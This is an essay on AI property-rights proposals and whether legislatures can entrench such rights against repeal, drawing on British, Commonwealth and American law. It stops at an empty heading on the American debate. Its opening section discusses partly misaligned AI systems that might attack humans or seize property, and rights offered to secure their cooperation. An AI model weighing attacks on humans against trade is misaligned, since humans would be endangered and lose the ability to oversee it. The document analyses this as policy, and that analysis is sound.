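# Whether governments can bind future legislatures to honor AI rights

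## AI property rights and four meanings of binding a legislature

A legislature can usually undo what an earlier one did. It can abolish a tax, a licence or a type of company that an earlier law created, and people who relied on that law mostly have to live with the change. This is a problem for recent proposals to let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts in their own names. The proposals aim partly to give these systems a reason to cooperate with humans, and a right gives them less reason to cooperate if the next legislature can cancel it. The proposals therefore raise an old question of constitutional law, which is whether a government can make a promise that its successors have to keep.

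### What the proposals would grant

The most detailed proposal is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher. They argue that governments should give some AI systems the rights to make enforceable contracts, to own property, and to sue in tort (for wrongs such as the deliberate destruction of one's belongings). These are private law rights, which govern dealings between private parties, and corporations already hold them. The proposal covers systems that are at least as capable as humans, can carry out long plans of their own, and are partly misaligned, meaning that some of their goals conflict with what humans want.

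The argument rests mainly on contracts. An AI system might develop a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. Salib and Goldstein reason that a long run of such trades would be worth more to both sides than one attempt to destroy the other. Property and tort rights support the contracts. Without property rights, Salib and Goldstein say, governments or private individuals might immediately seize what a system earned. Without tort rights, it would be bargaining with people who could lawfully destroy it, so their offers would resemble threats. They add that a right to enforce contracts also implies a right to due process, at least in suits of these kinds.

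Salib and Goldstein would keep the set of rights small. They think that rights to privacy, self-improvement and reproduction (for an AI system, copying itself) would probably make humans less safe, and they take no firm view on voting and other political rights. They would also attach duties. The law might forbid AI systems to upgrade themselves without human oversight or to spend money on weapons or political influence, and it might stop recognising the property of a system that broke the rules. That system would lose its assets under the terms of the original grant, whereas repeal can take away the property rights of a system that has followed every rule.

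In *The case for AI property rights* (current version January 2026), Guive Assadi defends property rights on partly different grounds. Assadi argues that an AI system with assets has something to lose if the legal order collapses. Systems that seized human property would weaken confidence in all property, including their own, and each would risk being the next target. Assadi also expects that if AI systems could demand wages, companies would have a stronger motive to build systems that share their aims, because a company could recover its training costs only from systems that chose to repay it.

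Assadi identifies two differences from Salib and Goldstein, who assume that AI systems will want to buy human labour and take the degree of misalignment as given. The assumption about labour affects how long the rights would be useful. Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails in the long run if human work loses all value to AI systems. Assadi expects secure property to keep protecting humans even then, when they live entirely off what they own.

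Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for the same three rights. It argues that workers who cannot keep what they earn put in less effort and invent less, and that AI systems with goals of their own would behave the same way. Its historical evidence includes an estimate that the end of serfdom in Russia raised the country's total output by nearly 18 percent. That evidence concerns people, and it applies to AI systems only to the extent that they want things money can buy. *Against Coercion* (2026) uses the boldest wording, proposing that AI systems own their weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the computing resources they need to exist, and that this ownership be "unalienable".

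### Present law, and why the life of the rights matters

Under current law, an AI system is property. Its owner may copy, alter or delete it, and whatever it earns belongs to the owner. The system is not a legal person, meaning a human or organisation that can hold legal rights and duties in its own name.

In an American example, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to let a computer scientist register a copyright with his AI system as the sole author. The court reasoned in part that a copyright is property, that it belongs to the author from the moment of creation, and that "Machines do not have property". The judges were interpreting the Copyright Act and did not decide whether the Constitution itself requires a human author. They also observed that married women in the nineteenth century wrote works eligible for copyright when the law forbade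 them to own the copyrights. The law has previously extended ownership to people it once excluded, and nothing in the decision stops Congress from extending it to AI systems.

English law has a similar starting point. Only humans and bodies such as companies have legal personality. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) explains this in its account of a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. The Commission doubted that any existing AI system was advanced enough to qualify, but it expected the option of granting AI legal personality to come up more often. According to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, it also noted that different kinds of legal person can hold different rights. A statute could therefore let an AI system own bonds without letting it vote.

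Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count at least four US states that already explicitly prohibit AI personhood, though they also report that Delaware is exploring a company-like entity that an AI agent would run alone. They argue that almost any right for AI systems starts a slide toward human disempowerment, and that humans should keep control of the systems. Many voters might come to agree, so a legislature that grants AI property rights could easily be followed by one elected to abolish them.

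The prospect of repeal weakens the proposals even before it happens. In Salib and Goldstein's simple illustrative model, peaceful trade becomes worth more than a successful attack only after 1,667 exchanges, so a system that expected the rights to end early would have less reason to start trading. The economic case has the same weakness, since a worker who expects confiscation next year has little reason to invent anything this year. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a suggestion by Greenblatt and Fish that offering money to AI systems such as Claude may already be of some use in safety work, provided that whoever makes the offer can follow through. Even a modest deal of this kind depends on future property law if the system accepts payment today but plans to spend it in ten years.

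### Statutes, repeal and entrenchment

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, unlike a constitution or the rules that judges develop in deciding cases. A repeal is a later statute that ends an earlier one. Most repeals apply only to the future. When a legislature ends a tax credit for solar panels, households can no longer claim it the following year, but the government does not usually take back credits it has already paid.

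A repeal can also affect rights that people acquired while the old law was in force. Lawyers call these vested rights, and the standard example is title to land that the state has already conveyed. Legislatures interfere with vested rights less often than they change the rules for the future, and judges tend to read an unclear statute as leaving such rights intact. In the United Kingdom, the Interpretation Act 1978 makes that reading the default unless a later statute shows a contrary intention.

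Entrenchment means making a law impossible to repeal, or harder to repeal than an ordinary statute. Constitutions are the familiar example. Amending the US Constitution ordinarily requires a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress and approval by three-quarters of the states. Whether a legislature can give one of its own statutes similar protection is much more contested.

In a hypothetical case, a legislature passes an AI Property Act in 2027 that lets registered AI systems own assets. This register would reverse the usual idea; *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), for instance, treats AI agents as valuable property and proposes a registry to identify the owner or controller responsible for each one. One registered system earns money and buys $60 million in government bonds and $40 million in computing hardware. In 2031 a newly elected legislature repeals the Act and transfers everything the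 system owns to the state. The system's position depends a good deal on whether the legislature is the UK Parliament, a US state legislature or the US Congress, because each works under different constitutional limits.

The 2031 statute ends the system's power to acquire more property and takes $100 million that it already owns. The legislature could have barred new acquisitions and left the $100 million alone. Even then, someone would have to decide who could sell the bonds or sue if the hardware were stolen, because the 2027 Act was the only source of the system's power to own anything.

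Legal protection for vested rights covers what an owner has already acquired, but Salib and Goldstein's argument depends mainly on trades that have yet to happen. A bar on new earnings would damage the proposals by ending those trades, even if it took none of the system's existing money. A legal form could therefore protect the whole $100 million and still give the system little reason to go on cooperating.

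### Four meanings of "bind"

The claim that the legislature of 2027 has bound the legislature of 2031 could mean any of four things, with very different consequences for the AI system.

1. The repeal is void. A court would refuse to give effect to the 2031 statute, and the system would keep its bonds and its hardware. *Against Coercion* seems to call for something this strong, because it compares an AI system's ownership of its weights and computing resources to a human's right to bodily integrity. ("Unalienable" strictly describes a right that the holder cannot give away, which is a different protection from a right that the state cannot take.)

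2. The repeal needs a harder procedure. Suppose the 2027 Act provides that only a two-thirds vote can repeal it. If that provision works, a bare majority in 2031 fails. A two-thirds majority succeeds, and the system then loses $100 million and gets nothing for it. How much the protection is worth depends on how hard the votes are to find, and an AI system without political rights would have to rely on humans to withhold them.

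3. The repeal is valid but the state must pay for it. The state gets the bonds and the hardware, and the system gets a claim to money. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution works this way: when the government takes private property for public use, it must pay just compensation. The clause does not forbid the taking, and it applies to the states as well as to the federal government. In the example the payment might come to about $100 million, provided that the law still recognises someone who can collect it.

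4. The repeal is lawful and free, but against the legislature's interest. No court will help the system, which loses everything and has no claim. If the legislature holds back, it does so because it expects confiscation to cost more than it brings in, perhaps because other AI systems would stop trading or investors would take fright.

The last of these is a prediction about behaviour. It belongs on the list because much of the case for AI rights rests on it, though a lawyer might fairly object that it binds nobody. Assadi asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. The law forbids it, but the other states could change the law by constitutional amendment, and they could easily win a civil war. Assadi's explanation is partly goodwill toward Alaskans, but mostly that a total seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere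 and cause an economic catastrophe. Assadi hopes AI property would become safe in the same way.

Salib and Goldstein also rely mostly on interest, and they do not seem to want a repeal to be void in every case. The best argument they find against granting the rights too early is that humans might be unable to agree to withdraw them later. They answer that a frightening attack by AI systems would unite people, and that the rights would then be unlikely to stand in the way. They add that when rights exist for the sake of human safety, overriding them to protect human safety has lower moral stakes than overriding the rights of humans. That may reassure human voters, but it gives an AI system deciding whether to trust the 2027 Act a reason for doubt, since the system could behave perfectly and still lose its property because of what some other system did.

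A legislature could also make the right nearly worthless without repealing it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a future government could tax AI systems so heavily that their property and contract rights became trivial. In the example, the legislature of 2031 could leave the AI Property Act on the books and impose a 95 percent tax on assets that AI systems own, which would leave the system with $5 million. They think the danger is modest, because foreign companies and non-citizen immigrants also lack some or all political rights, and few governments tax them at such rates. They again explain this restraint by the government's own interest, since a ruinous tax would throw away the gains from trade that made the rights worth granting. If they are right, a promise never to repeal the Act would be worth little to the system unless it also limited what the state could do while the Act remained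 in force.

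## The view that no legislature can bind the next

Suppose the AI Property Act of 2027 contained one more clause: "No later Act may repeal this Act or take property held under it." On the traditional British view, parliamentary sovereignty means that Parliament can make or unmake any law but cannot limit its successors, so the Parliament of 2031 could repeal the clause along with the rest of the Act.

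In 1495, after decades of civil war over the crown, Parliament tried to bind its successors. A statute of Henry VII promised those who fought for the reigning king that no later Act would punish them as traitors for it. They needed the promise because a rival might win and summon a Parliament of his own. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought the statute could not restrain a later Parliament, because Acts "derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not". The American chief justice John Marshall stated the same principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), but then found a limit to it.

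### Dicey's argument from sovereignty

The standard statement of the doctrine is in A.V. Dicey's *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885). Dicey wrote that Parliament has "the right to make or unmake any law whatever", and that under English law nobody has a right to set aside what Parliament enacts.

The rule that no Parliament can bind its successors follows from parliamentary sovereignty. If Parliament passed an Act and declared it permanent, next year's Parliament would still have the same authority as the one that passed it. If the declaration prevented repeal, there would be a law that Parliament could not unmake, and Parliament would no longer be sovereign. Dicey, who called limited sovereignty "a contradiction in terms", concluded that a sovereign power cannot restrict itself by statute and remain sovereign.

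Dicey also gave examples. The 1707 union of England and Scotland required professors at Scottish universities to subscribe to the Presbyterian confession of faith, supposedly forever, but Parliament repealed most of this requirement in 1853. In 1778, hoping to end the American war, Parliament declared that it would no longer tax the colonies for revenue. Dicey thought that breaking this promise would be terrible policy, but that British judges would have to treat a new tax as valid law.

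He allowed one exception, which is that a sovereign can abdicate by ending its own existence or handing its authority to another body. Britain did something close to this when its colonies became independent. Abdicating would be a drastic way to protect a property right.

Dicey's argument is less conclusive than he made it sound. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart pointed out that unlimited power can mean two things. It can mean that every Parliament is always free of legal limits, so none can bind the next. It can also mean that Parliament has the power to limit itself, so one Parliament could bind later ones, which would then lack that unlimited power. Both ideas are consistent, and Hart thought that only the practice of courts and officials could show which one describes Britain.

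### Wade's argument from the courts

H.W.R. Wade wrote *The Basis of Legal Sovereignty* (1955) when the doctrine of unlimited parliamentary sovereignty was under attack. Scotland's most senior judge, for instance, had recently remarked that it was an English principle with no counterpart in Scottish law.

Wade argued that courts obey Acts of Parliament because judges accept a rule that they should, and he regarded this acceptance as a political fact on which the law depends. An Act could not establish the rule, because it would need the very authority it was supposed to create. The political fact has changed a few times in English history. After the execution of Charles I in 1649, courts enforced legislation made without a king, and after the Restoration in 1660 they treated the same legislation as void. In 1689 they accepted William and Mary. No valid statute authorised the judges to make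 any of these changes.

Wade argued that if no statute can create the rule of obedience, no statute can alter it either. A clause in the 2027 Act telling judges to ignore a later repeal would be an attempt to alter it. The judges of 2031 will follow whatever rule judges accept in 2031, and for centuries judges have accepted that they should apply the latest Act. Wade thought that only a revolution, meaning a break in what courts recognise as law, could change the rule, and that it "lies in the keeping of the courts".

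Wade's version is more persuasive than Dicey's because it does not depend on the definition of a word. It is also less absolute. Some promises would bind later Parliaments if British judges came to believe that they did, and such a change of belief is logically possible. An AI system deciding whether to rely on the 2027 Act would have to predict judges' attitudes several years ahead, because the text of the Act would not settle the question.

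There is also a democratic argument for the rule, though neither man relied on it much. Thomas Paine complained in 1791 about the vanity of "governing beyond the grave", and a voter in 2031 might feel the same about a 2027 law that had turned out badly.

### Vauxhall Estates and Ellen Street Estates

The leading English cases concern slums. Under the Acquisition of Land (Assessment of Compensation) Act 1919, an owner whose land the state took compulsorily received roughly what a willing seller would get on the open market. A clause protecting the Act provided that inconsistent provisions in another statute authorising a purchase "shall cease to have or shall not have effect".

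Parliament then passed the Housing Act 1925, which set a harsher rule for slum clearance. Owners of condemned housing would receive only the value of the bare site. Owners argued that the 1919 clause overrode this rule. They read "cease to have" as covering existing statutes and "shall not have" as covering future ones.

*Vauxhall Estates v Liverpool Corporation* (1932) arose from a clearance scheme in Liverpool. The company claimed compensation on the terms set by a 1919 Act and lost. According to the case summary *Vauxhall Estates Ltd v Liverpool Corporation*, Mr Justice Avory said that no Act could effectively provide that "no future Act shall interfere with its provisions". When two statutes cannot both stand, the later one repeals the earlier, even without mentioning it. Lawyers call this implied repeal.

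Two years later the same argument reached the Court of Appeal. *Ellen Street Estates Ltd v Minister of Health* (2014), a post on a blog about London case law, describes the case of a Mr Lithman, who held leases in Ellen Street and Berner Street in Stepney. He did not object when the Minister of Health moved to buy the properties compulsorily in 1920, because he believed that the 1919 Act entitled him to compensation. Parliament changed the terms over the next five or six years, and his reliance on the earlier law did not help him. Lord Justice Maugham said that the legislature cannot "bind itself as to the form of subsequent legislation". If Parliament makes it plain that it is repealing part of an earlier statute, the courts must give effect to that intention.

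These cases are somewhat weak authority for the whole doctrine. The 1919 clause was ambiguous, and the judges could have read it as dealing only with older statutes. Avory stated his view tentatively, saying he would hold it "until the contrary were decided". Maugham's remark about form went further than the case required, since the owners were relying on a rule about compensation, not a special voting procedure. The cases are better evidence for the narrower point that a later Parliament could reduce the compensation an earlier one had promised landowners, even though the earlier one had tried to protect that promise.

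### Cancelling a claim to compensation

In 1965 Parliament went further and cancelled a claim that the country's highest court had already upheld.

In 1942 British forces in Burma destroyed installations belonging to the Burmah Oil Company and its subsidiaries to keep them from the advancing Japanese army. The companies sued the Crown, and in April 1964 the House of Lords, then the highest court, decided in their favour by three votes to two. The state owed nothing for property destroyed in the course of fighting, but a minister explained in Hansard (1965), the official record of parliamentary debates, that the judges had ruled that this exception did not cover these demolitions. They sent the case back to Edinburgh to settle the amount of compensation.

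An earlier government had warned the companies that it would legislate if they won, and its successor did so by introducing the War Damage Bill. A minister explained the bill's two parts in Hansard's *War Damage Bill* debate. One removed any right at common law (judge-made law) to compensation for destruction that the Crown authorised in wartime. The other applied that rule retroactively.

The House of Lords, Parliament's upper chamber, voted to delete the retrospective part of the War Damage Bill. Niall MacDermot, a Treasury minister, asked the Commons to restore it. Without it, he said, according to Hansard, 12 companies could pursue full compensation when no one else who had suffered war damage could. The Commons agreed and the Lords gave way. The War Damage Act 1965 required courts to dismiss claims already before them.

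The opponents had good arguments. One peer predicted in Hansard that foreign governments would use the Act as an excuse for seizing British property without proper payment. Even the Lord Chancellor, who supported the bill, accepted that retrospective legislation was generally wrong and contrary to the rule of law. The Indemnity Act 1920 was a precedent, since it had wiped out legal claims from the First World War, but a peer noted in Hansard that those claimants could turn to a statutory compensation scheme instead. These arguments were about whether Parliament should pass the Act, and nobody seriously doubted that it had the power to do so.

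Burmah Oil had relied on common law, so no earlier Parliament had promised it anything. The case is still relevant to AI property because it shows that Parliament can repeal a right to money just as it can repeal a right to land. An AI system that won a compensation case in 2032 could lose the award through a new statute in 2033.

Canada has a written constitution, but its Charter of Rights does not protect property, and the rule that no legislature can bind the next still has some force there. For decades the federal government managed pensions and other benefits for disabled veterans who could not handle their own money. Until 1990 it rarely paid them interest. Parliament then passed a statute that barred any claim for interest from the earlier years. Joseph Authorson, a veteran of the Second World War, sued on behalf of the others.

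The government conceded that it had owed the veterans a fiduciary duty, the strict duty of loyalty that a trustee owes. Authorson's lawyers relied on the Canadian Bill of Rights, a 1960 federal statute under which nobody may lose property except by "due process of law", and they won in the Ontario courts. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Authorson v. Canada* (2003). The judges accepted that Parliament had taken a property claim from vulnerable people in disregard of the state's duty to them, but held that it had the power to do so because its words were clear. The outcome is discouraging for AI systems, which would probably have less public sympathy than disabled veterans.

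The same court reached the opposite result in *Wells v. Newfoundland* (1999). Andrew Wells held a post on the province's public utilities board that was to last until he turned 70, provided he behaved well. The legislature reorganised the board and abolished the post. The Supreme Court agreed that it could do this but upheld an award of damages for breach of contract. The new statute did not mention Wells's right to compensation for losing the job, and the judges said they would assume that a government means to honour its obligations "unless it explicitly exercises its power not to".

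Wells kept his money because the legislature had not written a denial of compensation into the statute. It could have done so, and by the court's reasoning he would then have lost. The Canadian Parliament had included such a denial in the veterans' statute.

### Constitutional statutes and clear words

British judges have since made it harder for Parliament to repeal some statutes unintentionally. The biggest change came from membership of what is now the European Union. The European Communities Act 1972 gave European law effect in Britain and provided that later Acts would apply subject to that law. In 1988 Parliament passed a statute that kept many Spanish-controlled fishing companies, including Factortame, off the British shipping register, contrary to European law. In 1990 the House of Lords ordered the government not to enforce the 1988 rules against the companies while their legal challenge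 continued. Under the reasoning of *Ellen Street*, the 1988 statute should have overridden the 1972 Act because it was passed later.

Wade, by then one of Britain's senior public lawyers, called this a revolution. Adams (2014) explains in *Wade's Factortame* that Wade thought the judges had adopted a new ultimate rule about which laws to obey. Adams disagrees, pointing to the uncertainty that existed before the judges established their rule. He also thinks Parliament could probably have overridden European law without repealing the 1972 Act, by declaring that a new statute applied "notwithstanding" it. Parliament instead legislated in 2018 to repeal the Act, which was the statute that had come closest to binding later Parliaments. The repeal took effect when Britain left the European Union in January 2020, less than 50 years after the Act was passed.

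The idea of a protected class of statutes comes from *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002), in which Lord Justice Laws said that some Acts have constitutional status, among them Magna Carta, the European Communities Act 1972 and the Human Rights Act 1998. Digestible Notes' *Implied Repeal and Constitutional Statutes cases* quotes the rule as "Ordinary statutes may be impliedly repealed. Constitutional statutes may not." To repeal a constitutional statute, Parliament must use express words, or words so specific that no other meaning is possible. Laws did not need the rule to decide the case, but later judges have taken it seriously.

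An AI Property Act might meet Laws's test, which covers statutes that shape the relationship between citizen and state in a general way, or that enlarge or reduce fundamental rights. A court would have to decide whether an AI system's power to own bonds is a fundamental right, and that seems doubtful. Even if the Act met the test, the system would not gain much, since Laws also said that Parliament could not forbid the repeal of the 1972 Act.

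The Supreme Court's decision in *Allister* (2023) showed how little protection constitutional status gives a statute. Unionist politicians from Northern Ireland challenged the post-Brexit trading arrangements, relying on the Acts of Union of 1800, which had put the people of Britain and Ireland on an equal footing in trade. Few statutes have a better claim to constitutional status. But Parliament's Brexit legislation had made every enactment subject to the withdrawal agreement, in general words that did not name the Acts of Union. The court unanimously held that this settled the conflict. It called the debate about constitutional statutes academic because Parliament had already given a clear answer.

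Individual judges have occasionally suggested that they might refuse to apply an extreme statute, notably in the *Jackson* case of 2005. None of them was discussing confiscation, and when Parliament confiscated a claim in 1965, the courts obeyed.

### The threat to cancel wind-power contracts

The doctrine is at issue in a current dispute over renewable energy, in which investors have a great deal of money at stake. Britain supports wind and solar farms through contracts for difference, which guarantee a generator a fixed price for its electricity for up to 20 years. In July 2025 Richard Tice, deputy leader of the right-wing populist party Reform UK, wrote to energy companies ahead of an auction of these contracts known as AR7. He told them that a Reform government would "seek to strike down all contracts signed under AR7" and that they would bid at their own risk (Lloyd 2025, *Reform gives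 power companies ‘formal notice’*).

Solar Energy UK (2025), a trade body, replied that cancellation was "legally questionable". In a letter described in The Guardian's *Labour MPs challenge Richard Tice over Reform UK’s plan*, 59 Labour MPs went further. They pointed out that the companies' contracts are with the Low Carbon Contracts Company, a private company that the energy department owns, and said a Reform government therefore could not strike them down without overriding contract law. Tice retreated within hours. Murray's *'Clown car economics'* quotes him as admitting that "a legally binding contract is a legally binding contract".

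Tice conceded more than he had to. The MPs were right that ministers cannot cancel these contracts on their own authority, but a government with a majority can ask Parliament to do it. The law firm WFW's *Green Energy Projects under Major Threat of Policy Change* (2026) finds "no constitutional bar" to cancelling subsidies or projects by legislation. The firm expects this to be expensive, with claims in contract, under the Human Rights Act and under investment treaties. A clearly worded Act could remove the contract claims. Judges could declare the Act incompatible with human rights, but they would still have to apply it. Foreign investors, however, can take treaty claims to international tribunals. WFW counts 24 awards against Spain, totalling $1.6 billion, after the country withdrew solar subsidies.

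The warning letter may have had a legal purpose. Turver notes in *Mitigating the Risks of Ending Net Zero* that the contracts compensate generators for certain changes in the law, typically those they could not have foreseen when they signed. If opposition parties announced their plans in Parliament before the auction, a later government could argue that the change was foreseeable. An opponent of AI property could prepare the same argument in 2027 by promising repeal from the first day.

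The government went ahead with the auction anyway, and in January 2026 it awarded contracts for 8.4 gigawatts of offshore wind. WindEurope's *UK awards 8.4 GW in Europe’s largest offshore wind auction ever* (2026) reports average prices of £91.20 per megawatt-hour in England and Wales and £89.49 in Scotland. The threat did not scare bidders away, but it is harder to tell from the prices alone whether they charged extra for the risk.

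By May 2026 Tice was again promising to scrap the contracts, according to *Reform government could cause Truss-style chaos, says renewables industry* (2026), a Guardian report that the Sylhet Mirror republished. The industry's chief lobbyist replied that developers could sue to get their money back, so the policy would save nothing. In September Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) still listed scrapping existing renewable contracts among Reform's plans. The party had only a handful of MPs, but until recently it had led the national polls for more than a year.

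In April 2026 the current government itself changed the inflation measure for two older subsidy schemes, which WFW calls retrospective because it affected existing projects. In November it paused the 2027 auction (Oliver, 2026, *Burnham to halt wind and solar subsidies in net zero climbdown*, the Telegraph). The pause does not affect existing contracts, and the next auction, AR8, opened later that month. Enerdata's *The UK launches AR8 auction with GBP1 initial budgets* (2026) reports that ministers set a nominal opening budget of £1 for each main technology and will set the real budgets after seeing the bids.

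At the start of December 2026, the AR7 contracts stand and nobody has asked Parliament to cancel them. The investors who signed them are relying on election results, treaty claims and the damage that cancelling would do to other investors' confidence. The April change is probably the better guide to what an AI system should expect from an ordinary government, which may find it easier to reduce what it promised than to cancel it outright.

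### The AI Property Act under the UK Parliament

If the legislature in the running example is the UK Parliament, what happens to the AI system's $100 million depends on how thorough the drafters of the 2031 Act are.

If a later legislature states only that the 2027 Act is repealed, the AI system has a good argument for keeping what it already owns, because the Interpretation Act preserves vested rights by default.

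Suppose instead that the 2031 Act transfers the bonds and the hardware to the Treasury and has no provision on payment. British judges have long presumed that Parliament does not intend to take property without compensation, and the House of Lords applied that presumption in *De Keyser's Royal Hotel* (1920), after the army took over a London hotel. The system could ask for about $100 million on this basis. But judges developed the presumption for human owners and their companies, and they might apply it less generously to a claimant whose legal status Parliament had just abolished.

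Competent drafters would close this gap by adding that no compensation is payable and that courts must dismiss any claim, as Parliament did in 1965. The system would then lose everything. Neither the clause forbidding repeal nor constitutional status would prevent this, because the new Act would expressly repeal the 2027 statute by name.

British law requires Parliament to be explicit if it wants to take away the system's rights. That has some value, because a minister has to defend the explicit words in public. In 1965 the government had to fight the House of Lords over such words, but Burmah Oil had peers willing to take up its cause. An AI system would need to find peers willing to do the same, possibly soon after an election that its opponents had won by promising to take its property.

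## The view that a legislature can make repeal harder to pass

The legislature that passes the 2027 AI Property Act might accept that it cannot forbid repeal and try to make repeal difficult instead. It could require a two-thirds vote or a referendum before any later Act took the system's bonds and hardware. Lawyers call this a manner-and-form rule because it governs how a legislature passes a law but doesn't restrict what the law can contain. Some constitutional lawyers think that even a sovereign Parliament could bind its successors in this way.

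### Changing what counts as an Act

Ivor Jennings argued for this view in *The Law and the Constitution* (1933). Judges who obey Acts of Parliament need a rule for recognising them. A resolution of the House of Commons is not an Act, however many members vote for it. A bill normally becomes an Act when the Commons and the Lords pass it and the monarch assents, and this rule is itself part of the law. Jennings reasoned that if Parliament can change any law, it can change this one. If it added a referendum to the procedure for some subject, a bill on that subject that skipped the referendum would not be an Act, and judges would not have to obey it.

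R.F.V. Heuston refined the theory in *Essays in Constitutional Law* (1961). He thought courts could ask whether the right people had passed a bill by the right steps, but not whether Parliament had power over the subject. On his view, a clause making the AI Property Act permanent would fail because it would put a subject beyond Parliament's reach, but a clause requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal might work.

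Hart called Parliament's sovereignty "continuing" if it can never bind its successors and "self-embracing" if it can. He compared these to two ideas of an omnipotent God, one who can do anything at every moment and one who can also give up his omnipotence. The manner-and-form theory does not require full self-embracing sovereignty. Hart noted that a Parliament that requires a referendum on some subject has arguably just redefined the lawmaker for that subject. Parliament and the voters together could still pass any law they liked.

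Wade replied that no statute can alter the rule that determines what counts as an Act. Jennings thought this rule was ordinary judge-made law, which statutes alter all the time. He could point to the Parliament Act 1911, which lets the Commons and the monarch pass most bills without the Lords' consent after a delay. But the 1911 Act made legislating easier, and protecting AI rights from repeal would require a rule that makes it harder.

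### Trethowan, Harris and Ranasinghe

Courts in the former British Empire have enforced rules that made legislating harder. In 1929 the Parliament of New South Wales added section 7A to the state's Constitution Act. Under it, no bill to abolish the upper house, the Legislative Council, could go to the Governor for royal assent until voters had approved it in a referendum. Subsection 6 extended this requirement to any bill repealing section 7A.

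The next Parliament passed one bill repealing section 7A and another abolishing the Council, and the government planned to present both for assent without a referendum. Two members of the Council sued, and the High Court of Australia ruled for them by three judges to two in *Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v. Trethowan* (1931). The Privy Council, the London court that heard appeals from the empire, agreed in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v. Trethowan* (1932).

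Without subsection 6, a bare majority could have repealed the referendum requirement and then abolished the Council without a referendum. Something similar had happened in Queensland, whose constitution required a two-thirds majority to alter the upper house but did not protect that requirement. As a High Court judgment recounts, the legislature repealed it in 1908. A protecting clause therefore needs what lawyers call double entrenchment, meaning that it has to cover itself as well as the law it protects.

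The New South Wales legislature wrote section 7A, but the section got its force from a higher law, Britain's Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865. That Act let colonial legislatures change their own powers and procedure, provided they followed the "manner and form" that existing law required. The Privy Council based its decision on that proviso. Loveland, a constitutional scholar, calls its reasoning superficial, and the reasoning takes up only about three pages of the judgment.

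Owen Dixon, one of the majority judges in the High Court, considered what would happen if the British Parliament passed a clause like section 7A. He thought that presenting a repeal bill for royal assent without the required referendum would be unlawful, and that a court asked before assent would have to say so. If the monarch assented anyway, courts might have to decide whether Parliament had really legislated, a question Dixon did not answer.

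Edward McTiernan, who dissented, thought that section 7A only looked like a rule of procedure. In his view, it in substance took power away from the legislature, because it left the legislature powerless unless an outside body, the electorate, agreed. His objection would be stronger against a clause that let the registered AI systems vote on any repeal of the AI Property Act. Such a clause would protect the systems better than human votes could, but it would also give them a veto over legislation, a political right well beyond what Salib and Goldstein propose.

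*Harris v. Minister of the Interior* (1952) concerned voting rights in South Africa. The British statute that created the country's Parliament in 1909 protected the right of non-white men in the Cape to vote on the same terms as white men. Parliament could remove that protection only by a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together, and changing the two-thirds rule required the same vote. In 1951 a government committed to apartheid used ordinary majorities in each house to move voters classified as Coloured to a separate roll.

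By then Britain had freed South Africa from the 1865 Act, and the South African government argued that its Parliament was now as sovereign as Britain's. All five judges of the Appellate Division held the 1951 statute void. They said that a country can be sovereign even if its Parliament must follow a special procedure for some laws, and that "Parliament" here meant the legislature when it acted as the 1909 statute required.

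This limit came from the law that had created the legislature, not from a promise by an earlier South African Parliament. The voters' victory did not last. In 1955 the government used ordinary majorities to enlarge the Senate from 48 members to 89, most of them its supporters. This gave it the two-thirds majority it needed to remove the voters from the roll, which it did in 1956. The Appellate Division upheld the scheme by ten judges to one.

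The third case came from Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. Its constitution, which Britain had issued as an Order in Council, gave an independent commission the power to appoint judges. The constitution could be amended only if the Speaker certified that two-thirds of all members of the lower house had voted for the change. In 1958 Parliament set up tribunals to try bribery cases and let the government choose their members, but the bill had no such certificate. One of these tribunals sentenced a man named Ranasinghe to prison, and he argued that its members had not been lawfully appointed.

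In *The Bribery Commissioner v. Ranasinghe* (1964), the Privy Council held that a legislature cannot ignore the conditions for lawmaking in the instrument that gives it its power. The judges added that this applies even to a sovereign legislature, since a Parliament remains sovereign when its members fail to produce the necessary majority. That remark supports Jennings and Heuston. But the limit again came from a higher law, and the Privy Council pointed out that the United Kingdom has no governing instrument of that kind.

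None of the three cases shows a legislature binding its successors by its own authority alone. *Trethowan* comes closest, because the Parliament of 1929 chose the restriction, but a British statute made that choice effective. The UK Parliament of 2027 would have no higher statute to rely on.

### Jackson and the fox-hunting ban

British judges discussed the theory in *R (Jackson) v Attorney General* (2005), a House of Lords case. Supporters of fox-hunting challenged the Hunting Act 2004, which the Commons had passed without the Lords' consent. The Commons had used the procedure in the 1911 Act, as amended by a 1949 Act that shortened the delay from two years to one and had also passed without the Lords' consent. The challengers argued that the Commons could not use the 1911 Act to enlarge its own powers, so the 1949 and 2004 Acts were both invalid. All nine judges rejected the argument.

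Several judges in Jackson v Attorney General (2005) discussed whether Parliament could make laws harder to repeal, though they didn't need to settle this to decide the case. Lord Steyn said that Parliament could require a two-thirds majority in both houses for particular kinds of law, and that nobody could then disregard the requirement. Lady Hale observed that the Parliament Act 1911 had redefined Parliament by removing the need for the Lords' consent. She thought Parliament might well be able to redefine itself to add a requirement too, such as a special majority or a referendum, but she left the question "for another day". Lord Hope took the traditional view that Parliament cannot entrench an Act.

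The judges also discussed double entrenchment. The 1911 procedure does not apply to a bill extending the life of a Parliament beyond five years, but the Act does not expressly stop the Commons from using the procedure to delete this exception. Lord Bingham thought the Commons could do so and then use the procedure again to postpone an election. Most of the judges who addressed the point disagreed, reading the exception as implicitly barring its own removal by that procedure. Their reading limited what the Commons could do without the Lords, but the full Parliament could still remove the exception by an ordinary Act.

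*Jackson* offers some support for the view that a two-thirds clause protecting AI rights would work in Britain. Two senior judges were sympathetic to the idea, but their remarks do not bind later courts, and no British court has yet struck down an Act for breaking a special procedure that an earlier Parliament imposed.

### The American debate over entrenched statutes

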